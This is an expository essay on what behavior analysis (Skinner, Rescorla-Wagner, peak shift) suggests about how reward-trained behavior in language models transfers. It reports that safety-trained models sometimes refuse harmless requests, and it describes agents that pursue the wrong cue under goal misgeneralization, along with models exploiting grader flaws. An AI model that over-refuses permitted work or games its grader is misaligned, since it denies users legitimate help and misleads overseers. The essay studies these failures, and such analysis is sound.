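# What Behavior Analysis Teaches About Making Reward-Trained Behavior Transfer as Intended

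## Reward training in animals and in language models

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of a behavior change how often it occurs. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more. Psychologists have studied this process in the laboratory since the 1930s, and the science that grew out of their work, behavior analysis, is now widely applied in schools, clinics and hospitals. Reward-based fine-tuning is much newer but broadly similar. It starts with a pretrained language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

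Animal trainers and language model developers can reward only what the learner does during training, but they want the behavior to carry over to other settings. A dog owner wants the dog to sit at home as well as in class, and a developer wants a model that is honest with its graders to be honest with its users. Behavior analysts have worked on this problem for decades and have developed many practices for dealing with it. Some of these practices plausibly work on language models too, some plausibly do not, and many have not been tested.

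### Cue, response and consequence

The psychologist B. F. Skinner (1953) explained the basic arrangement in *Science and Human Behavior* with a pigeon that learns to stretch its neck. An experimenter cannot trigger a stretch the way a puff of air triggers a blink, so they have to wait for one. The pigeon gets food if it stretches while a signal light is on and nothing if it stretches while the light is off. Eventually it stretches only when the light is on.

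Skinner held that a description of this behavior must specify three terms. The light is the cue, or discriminative stimulus, a feature of the situation that has been present when the behavior produced reward. The stretch is the response. The food is the consequence, and it counts as reinforcement only because it makes stretching more frequent. The same food would not reinforce the behavior of a pigeon that had just eaten its fill. The rule connecting the three terms, that stretching produces food only when the light is on, is called the contingency. Discrimination training is rewarding a behavior when a cue is present and not when it is absent, and stimulus control is the degree to which the behavior comes to depend on the cue.

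The light "simply alters a probability of occurrence", as Skinner put it, rather than forcing the neck up. This description suits a language model unusually well, since a language model assigns probabilities to responses.

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from an even simpler setup. Skinner's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957) describes a partly soundproof box in which a pigeon pecks a translucent plate called the key. Each peck closes an electric circuit, which can bring a tray of grain within reach for about four seconds. Skinner chose pecking because it is easy to record and a bird can do it thousands of times without tiring. He measured the rate of pecking, and stable rates in these experiments differed by a factor of about 600. A single delivery of grain right after a peck raised the rate. Disconnecting the tray brought the rate back to its original level or lower, a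 decline that behavior analysts call extinction.

Experiments of this kind give up realism for control. The experimenter keeps the animal well below its normal weight so that food will work as a reward, shuts out distractions and knows the animal's whole history with the key, so there is little doubt about the cause when the pecking changes. But the pecking has no practical use, whereas applied work with people starts with a behavior that matters to somebody. A 2025 blog post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), the field's professional society, mentions speech in autistic people who had not spoken and cooperative behavior in prisoners and long-term psychiatric patients. A therapist working on such a behavior controls perhaps an hour of the person's day, cannot see most of the person's history, and succeeds only if the behavior also occurs at home or at work, where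 other people provide the consequences.

Laboratory work on people also links the two. James Holland, at the Naval Research Laboratories, had people watch a dial in a dark room, where they could see the pointer only by pressing a button that flashed a light. When the pointer moved off zero every three minutes, people pressed the button rarely after each movement and more often as the next one came due, much as a pigeon pecks when food becomes available at fixed times. Results like Holland's are a reason to think that pigeons and people share the basic process. They do not show how to get a child who learns new words in a clinic to use them in the kitchen. For questions about transfer, the applied studies are messier but often more relevant to a developer.

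### How reward changes a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In reward training, researchers therefore call the model a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in each situation. The model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, determine those probabilities, and all learning consists of changes to the weights.

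*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop step by step. The trainer draws a prompt, such as an arithmetic problem, from a prepared set. The model answers it several times, and the answers differ because the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. A grader scores each answer. The grader may be a person, another model or, for tasks with a checkable answer, a short program that returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better each answer scored than a baseline. It then changes the model's weights slightly, and the updated model answers the next prompt.

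In its plainest form the change in the weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt, $A$ the advantage and $\eta$ a small step size. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, raises the logarithm of the response's probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The rule does not refer to the model expecting or wanting reward, but researchers dispute whether training with it can still produce models that pursue reward.

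Ronald Williams published the rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) writes it out for a model small enough to follow by hand, which chooses a single token and has one set of weights per token. If the model picks a token that had probability $p$ and receives a reward of 1, the weights for that token move up in proportion to $1-p$, and the weights for each other token move down in proportion to its own probability. Rewarding one response therefore makes the others less likely, and rewarding a response that the model already gives 99 times in 100 barely raises its probability.

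The baseline can come from several places. A common choice now is the average of the responses to the same prompt, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For a group of responses with scores $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where std is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Take four answers to one arithmetic problem, two right and two wrong, with scores 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the answers lie 0.5 above or 0.5 below it. The squares of these distances are all 0.25, their average is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.5. Dividing by it gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm multiplies the gradient for each answer by its advantage, averages the four results and moves the weights a small step in the direction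 that comes out: toward the right answers and away from the wrong ones.

| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | all zero |

The other rows of the table show an effect that an animal trainer might not expect. A correct answer scores 1 in every row, but it gets a larger push when it is the only correct answer than when others are also correct, and when all four are right nothing changes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often groups are unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and answers it $G$ times, the chance is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, a group of eight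 answers is all wrong about two times in three. Across some 215,000 mathematics problems with known solve rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. One variant of the method skips dividing by the standard deviation, which would leave the first row of the table at plus and minus 0.5, and another discards unanimous groups and samples more. Most versions also cap how far a single update can move a response's probability.

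Two further features of the loop matter for transfer. First, when the grader gives one score per response, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in it, so the step that solved the problem, a needless detour and the tone of the opening sentence all become more likely together. Second, many recipes add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, the copy of the model saved before fine-tuning began. Clay and colleagues treat this penalty as part of the standard objective, used to keep the model fluent and discourage it from exploiting flaws in the grader. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04, but according to *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), current recipes for tasks with checkable answers mostly omit it.

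Like Skinner waiting for the pigeon to stretch, the algorithm can reward only what the model does. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular line of movie dialogue, with no credit for near misses. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it reliably, after about 40 updates with little change. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, because it produced the line too rarely for the algorithm to reinforce it.

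### Transfer as intended

Suppose a developer rewards a model for asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and all the training prompts concern travel bookings. The behavior will transfer as intended only if four conditions hold.

A model trained to ask clarifying questions should also ask them when someone makes an ambiguous request about a legal form or a piece of code, even if its training included no such requests. Behavior analysts call it generalization when a trained behavior appears in situations, or in forms, that the training did not include.

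The trained behavior also has to be limited to the situations where it is wanted. For example, a model that answers every request with a question has generalized too far.

The behavior has to depend on the right cue. If the ambiguous requests in training also happened to be short, the model may have learned to ask questions when a request is short. It can still do well on both of the preceding requirements, because as long as short requests are ambiguous and long ones are clear, responding to length produces the same behavior as responding to ambiguity. To find out which cue the model uses, a tester has to try long ambiguous requests and short clear ones. Similarly, if a relay clicked every time the pigeon's light came on, the bird's performance alone would not show whether it was responding to the light or the click.

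The behavior also has to last after training. For a pigeon, that means after the food stops. The weights of most deployed models stay fixed, so the absence of reward cannot weaken what they learned. But further training for some other purpose can undo the behavior, and in a long conversation the accumulated text may make the model less likely to show it.

Trainers can improve one of these while making another worse. Rewarding clarifying questions on a wider range of prompts would probably make the behavior appear in more situations, but if none of those prompts are clear requests, the model may well ask too often. A claim that a practice "improves generalization" is therefore hard to use without knowing which of the four was measured.

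### Where the comparison comes from

The idea that consequences select behavior is older than Skinner. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or stepping on a pedal, and timed their escapes. The cats scrambled about until they hit on the right movement by accident, and over repeated trials they made it sooner. They did not appear to work out how the latch worked. Thorndike generalized from this to the law of effect, under which responses that bring satisfaction in a situation become more likely to recur there, and responses that bring discomfort become less likely.

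Computer scientists deliberately drew on this idea when they built reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes the update rule above. Harvard Gazette's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models*, a short explainer about work at the university's Kempner Institute, treats Skinner's operant conditioning as the "prehistory" of the field. The ABAI post makes the same point from the psychologists' side. But computer scientists adopted little of the practical knowledge of animal trainers and therapists along with the principle, such as how many settings to train in or how to thin out rewards.

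The most direct attempt to apply that knowledge to language models is *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, posted on 17 December 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where much discussion of AI alignment takes place. Its pseudonymous author, foodforthought, is a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice by operant conditioning for 20 years and wrote the post at the suggestion of the alignment researcher Alex Turner. The post advises developers to start alignment training early, mark the exact point at which a response goes right or wrong, and, after an error, show the learner a better response and let it try again. It also advises them to vary irrelevant features so that the behavior does not stay tied to them, contrast similar cues so that it does not spread too far, and keep reinforcing it so that it does not fade.

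These suggestions come from someone who knows behavior analysis well but acknowledges not being an AI researcher and having learned about current fine-tuning practice mainly from a workshop and a conference. The post reports no experiments on models. It also needed a substantial correction, because the first version assumed that deployed models keep updating their weights in response to individual users. Readers pointed out that this is not common, and the author revised the text throughout and moved the ideas that depended on it to the end of the list. The correction most affected the advice about fading, since a behavior cannot fade for lack of reward once the learner has stopped learning. The mistake is easy to make because animal trainers can take it for granted that their animals are still learning. The post also uses "negative reinforcement" to mean punishment, whereas in behavior analysis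 the term means strengthening a behavior by taking something unpleasant away.

### A test for carrying over

Three questions help in deciding whether a practice from behavior analysis should work on models: whether it works on animals through the selection of behavior by its consequences, which animals and models share; whether it needs something that only animals have; and whether anyone has tried it on models.

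That the two share selection is more than a figure of speech. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that one can describe reward-based fine-tuning with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. The population here consists of the model's possible responses. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in a response, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies the response's probability. For any trait that one can read off the response itself, the average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

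$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

the covariance between the two. Imagine four equally likely answers, two right and two wrong, and an update that multiplies the probability of the right ones by 1.2 and of the wrong ones by 0.8. If one of the right answers opens with an apology and the others do not, apologies go from 25% of responses to 30%, although the grader took no notice of them. Soubki and colleagues checked the equation exactly on a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, and by sampling on a small language model learning arithmetic. In both cases it tracked the measured changes closely.

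The equation's success is unsurprising, because it follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any training that shifts probability among responses, with or without reward. The experiments mainly confirm that one can estimate the quantities well enough to be useful. The equation does not explain why an update raises one response's probability more than another's, or how far the effect of a reward on one prompt spreads to other prompts. These depend on the nervous system in a pigeon and on the network and its pretraining in a model, and there is no reason to assume that they are the same in both. Shared selection is therefore a good argument for a practice that works by changing which responses earn reward and in which situations, but a weak argument for one that relies on how the learner generalizes.

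Differences between animals and language models rule out some training practices, but fewer than one might expect. Animals get hungry and tired, have a period of heightened learning early in life, and never stop learning from what happens to them. Some practices use one of these traits only incidentally, and a developer can substitute something else.

Experiments on models are stronger evidence than either line of reasoning. Even a persuasive argument from mechanism does not make up for a missing experiment, and it should yield to an experiment that contradicts it. The ABAI post warns that there is "no guarantee of a strict parallel" between human behavior and the behavior of AI systems, and it calls for basic experiments on models like those that behavior analysts ran on animals between about 1940 and 1960.

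Each practice gets one of four verdicts. It carries over if experiments on models show that it works in much the same way as it does on animals or people. It carries over in altered form if it works only after developers adapt it to how models learn. It fails to carry over if experiments on models have produced evidence against it, or if it depends on something that models lack and that has no substitute. Otherwise it counts as untested, however promising it looks.

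When an animal never performs the behavior a trainer wants, the trainer usually turns to shaping. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, Skinner first gave it food for turning toward the spot, then for moving closer, and finally only for touching it with its beak. Shaping works by selection and requires only that behavior vary, so it isn't specific to animals. Clay and colleagues tried a similar method on language models by replacing all-or-nothing scores with partial credit. In the dialogue task, a response scored higher the fewer edits it needed to match the target line, and in a mathematics task, the model earned credit for each of five useful intermediate results. They found that training with partial credit can teach a model behaviors it almost never produced at the start. The trainer doesn't have to raise the standard by hand, because GRPO compares each response's score with the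 group's average. A score of 0.4 earns a positive advantage while the average is 0.3, but a negative one once the average has reached 0.6.

So shaping carries over to language models, provided that the partial scores are accurate. Clay and colleagues could ensure this because they worked on a single known problem. They acknowledge that scoring the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning has had mixed results elsewhere.

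## Which cue comes to control a rewarded behavior

Shaping can get a behavior started, but it doesn't determine which cues will control it. A reward doesn't indicate which feature of the situation mattered, so any feature that regularly accompanies the reward can come to control the behavior. For example, a behavior meant to depend on whether a request is ambiguous might come to depend on the request's length instead.

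### How far control spreads

To find out whether a behavior depends on a particular feature, an experimenter changes that feature and sees whether the behavior changes. In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish tested color this way. They trained pigeons to peck a key lit by a single wavelength, either 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometers (nm) depending on the group, a range from green to orange. Pecking produced food at unpredictable times, about once a minute, because birds trained this way keep pecking long after the food stops. The experimenters then stopped the food and showed each bird eleven wavelengths in random order. The birds pecked most at their training color and less and less at colors further from it on either side, so a plot of pecking against wavelength looked roughly like a tent. Psychologists call a plot of responding against the value of a stimulus a generalization gradient.

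A steep gradient means that the behavior depends closely on the feature, and a flat one means that it hardly does. In experiments published in 1960 and 1962, Jenkins and Harrison produced both kinds of gradient with the same 1,000 hertz (Hz) tone. For one group of pigeons, the tone and the light in the box came on together, and pecking produced food only during those periods. When later tested with tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz, these birds pecked about equally during all of them. A second group got food for pecking during the 1,000 Hz tone but not during a 950 Hz tone, and its gradient was steep. The tone had accompanied every reward in the first group too, but so had the light, and those birds could use the light alone to tell when pecking would produce food.

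The flat gradient is hard to reconcile with Guttman and Kalish's result, since their birds had no contrasting color in training either. The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* discusses several possible explanations, one of which is that pigeons have had a lifetime of practice with colors. Riley and Leuin tested this by raising birds under light of 589 nm only and training them to peck a disk of that color. The birds still pecked more at a disk of 569 nm than at one of 550 nm, so they had some gradient for color even though they had seen only one color before the test. Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel raised birds with a single sound, and these birds had flat gradients for pitch. In contrast to Riley and Leuin, Peterson found fairly flat color gradients in ducklings raised in one color. Learners seem to start with some distinctions and acquire others only when training requires it. A language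 model likewise starts fine-tuning with many distinctions from pretraining, but a developer cannot assume that the model will use the one that matters.

More training with the same cue also sharpens control. Hearst and Koresko trained pigeons to peck a key with a vertical line for 2, 4, 7 or 14 sessions, then tested them with the line tilted. After 2 sessions, the birds pecked about 50% more at the vertical line than at a horizontal one. After 14 sessions, they pecked more than three times as much at the vertical line as at the horizontal one. A delay between training and test usually flattens the gradient.

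### When several cues accompany the reward

George Reynolds's 1961 experiment is the best-known demonstration that different cues can come to control the behavior of two learners given identical training (described in Vila and Monroy, 2015, *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*). Two pigeons saw a white triangle on a red background alternate with a white circle on a green background. Pecking produced food about every three minutes while the triangle was showing and never while the circle was. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the food and presented the triangle, the circle, the red and the green separately. One bird pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at the red. Both pecked little at the circle and the green.

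Two birds are enough to show that learners can diverge like this, but too few to estimate how often they do. Later experiments with pigeons mostly found that color controlled pecking more than shape did. Wilkie and Mason (1976) also questioned the test. They measured how quickly birds learned a new discrimination with each part of the compound, rather than counting pecks without food, and concluded that both parts had acquired some control. A cue may therefore have acquired some control even if it has no visible effect in one test.

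Vila and Monroy ran a version of the experiment in which four students had to click a hidden spot on a computer screen to escape a collapsing Maya temple. The spot lay in the right angle of a triangle and next to a purple glyph. When the researchers separated the two cues, all four students relied more on the glyph. When the researchers changed the glyphs' color in a second experiment, control shifted to the angle. So which of two equally reliable cues controls behavior depends at least partly on how noticeable each one is.

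Restricted control of this kind can be a serious practical problem. In 1971 Ivar Lovaas and colleagues taught children to press a bar when a red floodlight came on, a loudspeaker played noise and a cuff pressed on the child's leg, all at the same time. They then presented each cue alone. Children without disabilities responded about equally to all three. The autistic children responded mainly to one, the light for some and the noise for others, and children with intellectual disabilities fell in between. When Lovaas and colleagues trained an ignored cue by itself, it came to control the response, which showed that the autistic children could sense it.

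### A formula for cue competition

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that accounts for many of these results. They designed it for Pavlovian conditioning, in which a cue predicts food or a shock regardless of what the animal does, but researchers have often applied it to rewarded behavior as well. Each cue $i$ has a strength $V_i$, and after a trial the strength of every cue that was present changes by

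$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \, \beta \, (\lambda - \Sigma V).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the salience of the cue, or how noticeable it is, and $\beta$ is a learning rate that depends on the reward. $\lambda$ is the total strength that the outcome can support, which can be set to 1 when reward comes and 0 when it does not. $\Sigma V$ is the combined strength of all the cues present. The difference in brackets measures how far the reward exceeds what the cues already predict. All the cues present share this difference, so the strength one cue gains is no longer available to the others.

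Suppose a trainer wants a behavior to depend on an intended cue with a salience of 0.1, but an incidental cue with a salience of 0.3 is always present too. Let $\beta$ be 1. On the first rewarded trial both strengths are zero, so the intended cue gains 0.1 and the incidental cue gains 0.3. Their sum is now 0.4, which is 0.6 short of 1, so on the second trial they gain 0.06 and 0.18. The incidental cue always gains three times as much as the intended cue, and the gains stop when the sum reaches 1, so the intended cue ends up at 0.25 and the incidental cue at 0.75. Psychologists call this overshadowing. More training of the same kind does not help, because the sum is already within 0.01 of 1 after ten trials.

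The rule also covers blocking. If the incidental cue already has a strength of 1 before the intended cue is added, the difference is zero from the start and the intended cue gains nothing. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats to fear a noise, then gave them shocks after the noise and a light together. The rats showed little fear of the light alone. Johnson (1968), in *Some determiners of attention*, reported something similar in pigeons, which pecked mostly at the part of a two-part display that they already knew. A trainer can also use blocking by establishing the intended cue first, so that incidental cues that appear later gain little strength.

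If the incidental cue has already taken over, the trainer can add trials on which it appears alone and no reward follows. On these trials $\lambda$ is 0, so the incidental cue loses 0.3 of its current strength each time. On the next rewarded trial, the two cues together predict too little reward, so both gain strength. The intended cue keeps its gains because it never appears on an unrewarded trial, while the incidental cue loses strength each time it appears alone. The strengths stop changing only when the intended cue is at 1 and the incidental cue is at 0.

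| Training so far | Intended cue | Incidental cue |
|---|---|---|
| One rewarded trial with both cues | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Many rewarded trials with both cues | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Then 10 unrewarded trials with the incidental cue, alternating with rewarded trials with both | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The same, 50 of each | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Reward-based fine-tuning has a comparable stopping point, because under GRPO a prompt stops affecting the weights once all its sampled answers get the same score. If short requests in training are always ambiguous and long ones always clear, a model that relies on length will soon get the top score on every prompt, and the reward will then no longer push it to use ambiguity as the cue. The parallel is inexact because the Rescorla-Wagner rule compares a reward with a prediction, while an advantage compares one response with others. But in both cases, an incidental cue that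 works well enough removes the pressure to learn the intended one.

The rule treats salience as fixed, so by itself it cannot explain why Reynolds's two birds came to respond to different cues. Theories of attention explain this better because they allow the weight a learner gives to a feature to change. According to *Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026), theories of animal and human category learning share the idea that learners spread their attention over many features at first and gradually narrow it to the relevant ones. Chance differences early on could then grow until two learners respond to different cues.

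### Discrimination training as a cure

The unrewarded trials in this example are a form of discrimination training. Jenkins and Harrison's 950 Hz tone served the same purpose, making food depend on pitch, and the pecking then came to depend on pitch too. The trainer needs cases in which one cue is present without the other, and has to reward the behavior only when the intended cue is present. Rewarded trials with the intended cue alone would work as well, and under the Rescorla-Wagner rule they lead to the same strengths of 1 and 0. For the clarifying questions, a developer would add short clear requests and long ambiguous ones to the training, and reward questions only on the ambiguous ones.

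A cue that controls a behavior can lose that control when it no longer helps predict reward. In *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination* (1969), pigeons saw lights of varying wavelengths while they heard sounds of varying pitch, and pecking was rewarded only at one combination. The experimenter then held either the light or the sound constant at its rewarded value and kept varying the other. In later tests, the constant stimulus had lost much of its control. Similarly, if every prompt in a later training stage contains the intended cue, and only some other feature separates good responses from bad ones, the model may come to rely less on the cue established earlier.

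To choose useful contrasting cases, the trainer first has to identify which cue wrongly controls the behavior. In *Responding in the Presence of Nontrained Stimuli*, Horner, Bellamy and Colvin (1984) sorted failures of generalization by what controlled the behavior. They worked mainly with students with disabilities, and most of their examples come from everyday tasks.

In the simplest failure, an irrelevant cue controls the right behavior. Some students learn to cross a street when another person starts to cross, so they may follow a careless pedestrian into traffic or stand through a walk signal when alone. Horner and colleagues cite other cases in which furniture or the trainer's own movements became the cue. They recommend training with examples in which the irrelevant cue is present but the behavior is wrong, along with examples in which the behavior is right without the cue.

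A learner may also arrive with an old habit that is stronger than the new behavior. An 11-year-old student who did not speak learned hand signs for things the student usually grabbed, but kept grabbing and yelling outside the training sessions. This stopped only after the trainers taught signing at the times and places where the grabbing usually happened. Grabbing had worked for the student, so Horner and colleagues caution against treating a new situation as if the learner had no history with it. They advise trainers to include the cue that triggers the old habit in training, even though the learner will make more mistakes at first. Pretrained models have a vast history of this kind, and a rewarded behavior competes with whatever the model already tends to do.

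Another worker learned which holes in a circuit board were for a resistor, a small electronic part, with red, blue and brown stripes. He then put a red, green and orange resistor and a red, brown and black one in the same holes, because only the red stripe controlled what he did. To prevent this, training needs near misses that have some of the relevant features but not all. A model rewarded for declining requests that are both dangerous and specific would also need training requests that are dangerous but vague, and others that are specific but harmless.

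The last failure is using the trained form of a behavior where a different form is needed. Students who learned to operate vending machines by pushing a button also pushed on machines that had a lever to pull. The solution is to train several forms of the behavior, which is part of the broader question of how varied the examples should be.

Discrimination training can also fail. In the textbook chapter *Stimulus Control and Performance*, Staddon describes experiments in which Jenkins and Sainsbury showed pigeons two displays that differed in one small element. When the extra element was on the rewarded display, the birds learned the difference easily. When it was on the unrewarded display, they kept pecking at both. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain this failure, because it predicts that the extra element will take on a negative strength and the birds will learn the difference. Staddon's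 explanation is that pigeons tend to peck directly at whatever signals food, and in the second arrangement the elements that signal food are on both displays. The birds also had little else to do during the brief trials. The difficulty largely disappeared when the experimenters put the elements so close together that the birds treated the display as a whole. The pigeons' reasons for failing may not apply to language models, but a developer who teaches a model to help unless some small detail makes a request unacceptable is using the arrangement that was harder for the pigeons, and it would be worth checking whether it is harder for models too.

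Having something else to do can help an animal withhold a behavior when it isn't rewarded. Hinson and Staddon rewarded four rats for pressing a lever during one signal but not during another. The rats pressed much less during the unrewarded signal when they had a running wheel than when they had none. For a model, the natural equivalent is to reward a specific good alternative on the contrasting prompts, such as a direct answer instead of a needless question. Rewarding the direct answer also makes the question less likely.

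### Peak shift and training without errors

Training an animal to discriminate between a rewarded cue and an unrewarded one can make it respond most to a cue that was never rewarded, an effect psychologists call peak shift. In 1959 Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit at 550 nm and gave them nothing for pecking at a slightly longer wavelength, which was 555 nm in one group and 560, 570 or 590 nm in others. Birds trained only with the 550 nm key later pecked most at 550 nm. Birds that had learned the hardest discriminations pecked most at around 540 nm. The peak moved away from the unrewarded wavelength, and it moved further when that wavelength was closer to the rewarded one.

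Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation for such effects in the 1930s. Reward creates a gradient of attraction around the rewarded value, and the absence of reward creates a gradient of inhibition around the unrewarded value. The animal's behavior follows the difference between the two. With made-up numbers for a rewarded color of 550 nm and an unrewarded one of 560 nm, the calculation looks like this:

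| Wavelength | Attraction | Inhibition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 540 nm | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 550 nm | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 560 nm | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The difference is greatest at 540 nm, although attraction alone is greatest at 550 nm. Spence's account correctly predicts the direction of the shift, but it also implies that the birds should peck less overall after discrimination training. Hanson's birds pecked more at their new favorite color than the comparison group did at 550 nm. Reynolds had found a related effect, now called behavioral contrast, in which pigeons pecked faster at a red key when pecking at a green key stopped producing food, even though the reward for red had not changed. Staddon's explanation is that the birds can do other things while the green key is lit, which leaves them more time to peck while the red key is lit. A language model does not divide its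 time between prompts, so there is no obvious way for this kind of contrast to arise in fine-tuning.

Peak shift need not last. When pigeons continued training with many unrewarded colors instead of one, their pecking eventually peaked at the rewarded color again. Herbert Terrace found a training method that avoided the shift. In 1963 he taught pigeons to peck at a red key and not at a green one. He introduced the green key almost at once, at first dark and for only a few seconds, then made it brighter and left it on longer over many trials. These birds hardly ever pecked at green. Birds first shown the green key late and at full brightness pecked at it hundreds or thousands of times before they learned not to. Terrace reported a year later that birds trained without errors showed no peak shift, which suggests that the shift comes from responding without reward.

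His method is hard to copy with GRPO, because training on contrasting prompts that the model never gets wrong would leave the weights unchanged. The developer would have to show the model correct responses to imitate, or accept some errors. Errorless training is untested in reward-based fine-tuning, and its strict form may have no effect there.

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, because the requests resemble harmful ones. Ordinary generalization, in which refusals spread to similar requests, seems enough to explain most of these cases, but peak shift could also produce something like them. Suppose a developer rewards a model for helping with harmless requests and penalizes it for helping with similar harmful ones. If peak shift occurs, the model should help most readily with requests that resemble the harmful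 ones even less than the harmless training requests did. It should be more hesitant with the harmless requests it was trained on, which would look like excessive caution.

To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to rank requests from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, then train one model with reward at one point on that scale and a penalty at another, and a second model with only the reward. The researcher would then measure how often each model helps at every point on the scale. Nobody appears to have done this, so it is unknown whether over-refusal involves peak shift.

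### What maze agents learn to pursue

Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI agents on a version of CoinRun, a simple video game, in which the rewarded coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere after training, the agents often ran straight past it to the end of the level. The agents had the skill to get the coin, but the wrong cue, position, had come to control where they went. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common, as expected from discrimination training.

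Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question far more systematically. They trained agents to find an object in an eight-by-eight maze. Each agent was a neural network that saw the maze as an image and started with random weights. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and each move that didn't reach it incurred a penalty of 0.1. The object had one of three colors and one of four shapes, and they trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second object, which brought the total to 108 agents.

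As with Reynolds's triangle on red, the training gave no reason to prefer the object's color or its shape. To find out what each agent had learned, Brown and Young put it in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with a color or shape that no agent had trained on. Each pair was a separate test environment, with 100 runs in each.

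Most of the agents had consistent preferences in such mazes rather than wandering at random. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. In the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object about 90% of the time.

Salient features drove these preferences. Shape generally mattered more than color, and the cross mattered most. Black mattered least, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses in other colors to other red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred other red objects to diamonds in other colors. Whether the same red gained control therefore depended on the shape that accompanied it, as in overshadowing.

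Early training also affected the agent's final preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds at the end, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent relied on that feature even more and learned less about the new feature. After a red diamond, training on a red cross strengthened the preference for red, and the agent cared much less about crosses than one trained on the red cross from the start. This closely resembles blocking, because red was already enough to find the object. The order of training could change the final preferences considerably when the two objects shared a feature, but it had little effect when they didn't.

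Brown and Young explain these results with a method they call latent policy gradients. They replace the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, which together determine how much the agent values each color and shape. The value $v$ of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and the probability that the agent pursues it when there is nothing else to pursue is $\sigma(v) = e^v/(1+e^v)$. For each agent they simulate training as a series of small steps that raise the probability of pursuing the rewarded object. The size of a step is proportional to

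$$(1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v)),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that they estimate from the data. The first factor does the work of $\lambda - \Sigma V$ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It depends on the combined value of all the object's features and reaches zero when that value gets to $1/\tau$. Each feature also has its own learning rate, which corresponds to salience. Brown and Young acknowledge the debt to Rescorla and note that their method predicts overshadowing and blocking as well. Unlike the original rule, it also lets training on one feature directly raise or lower the value of another.

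Their estimated learning rates are 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. With these rates and the estimated effects between features, we can predict the results of different training histories. In the table, all values start at zero and each stage runs until learning stops, so the object trained last has a total value of 1, in units of $1/\tau$.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
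|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The cross gets two-thirds of the value if the agent trains on the red cross alone, but only a quarter if it trains on the red diamond first. The diamond keeps nearly all its value in the second stage, although it no longer appears.

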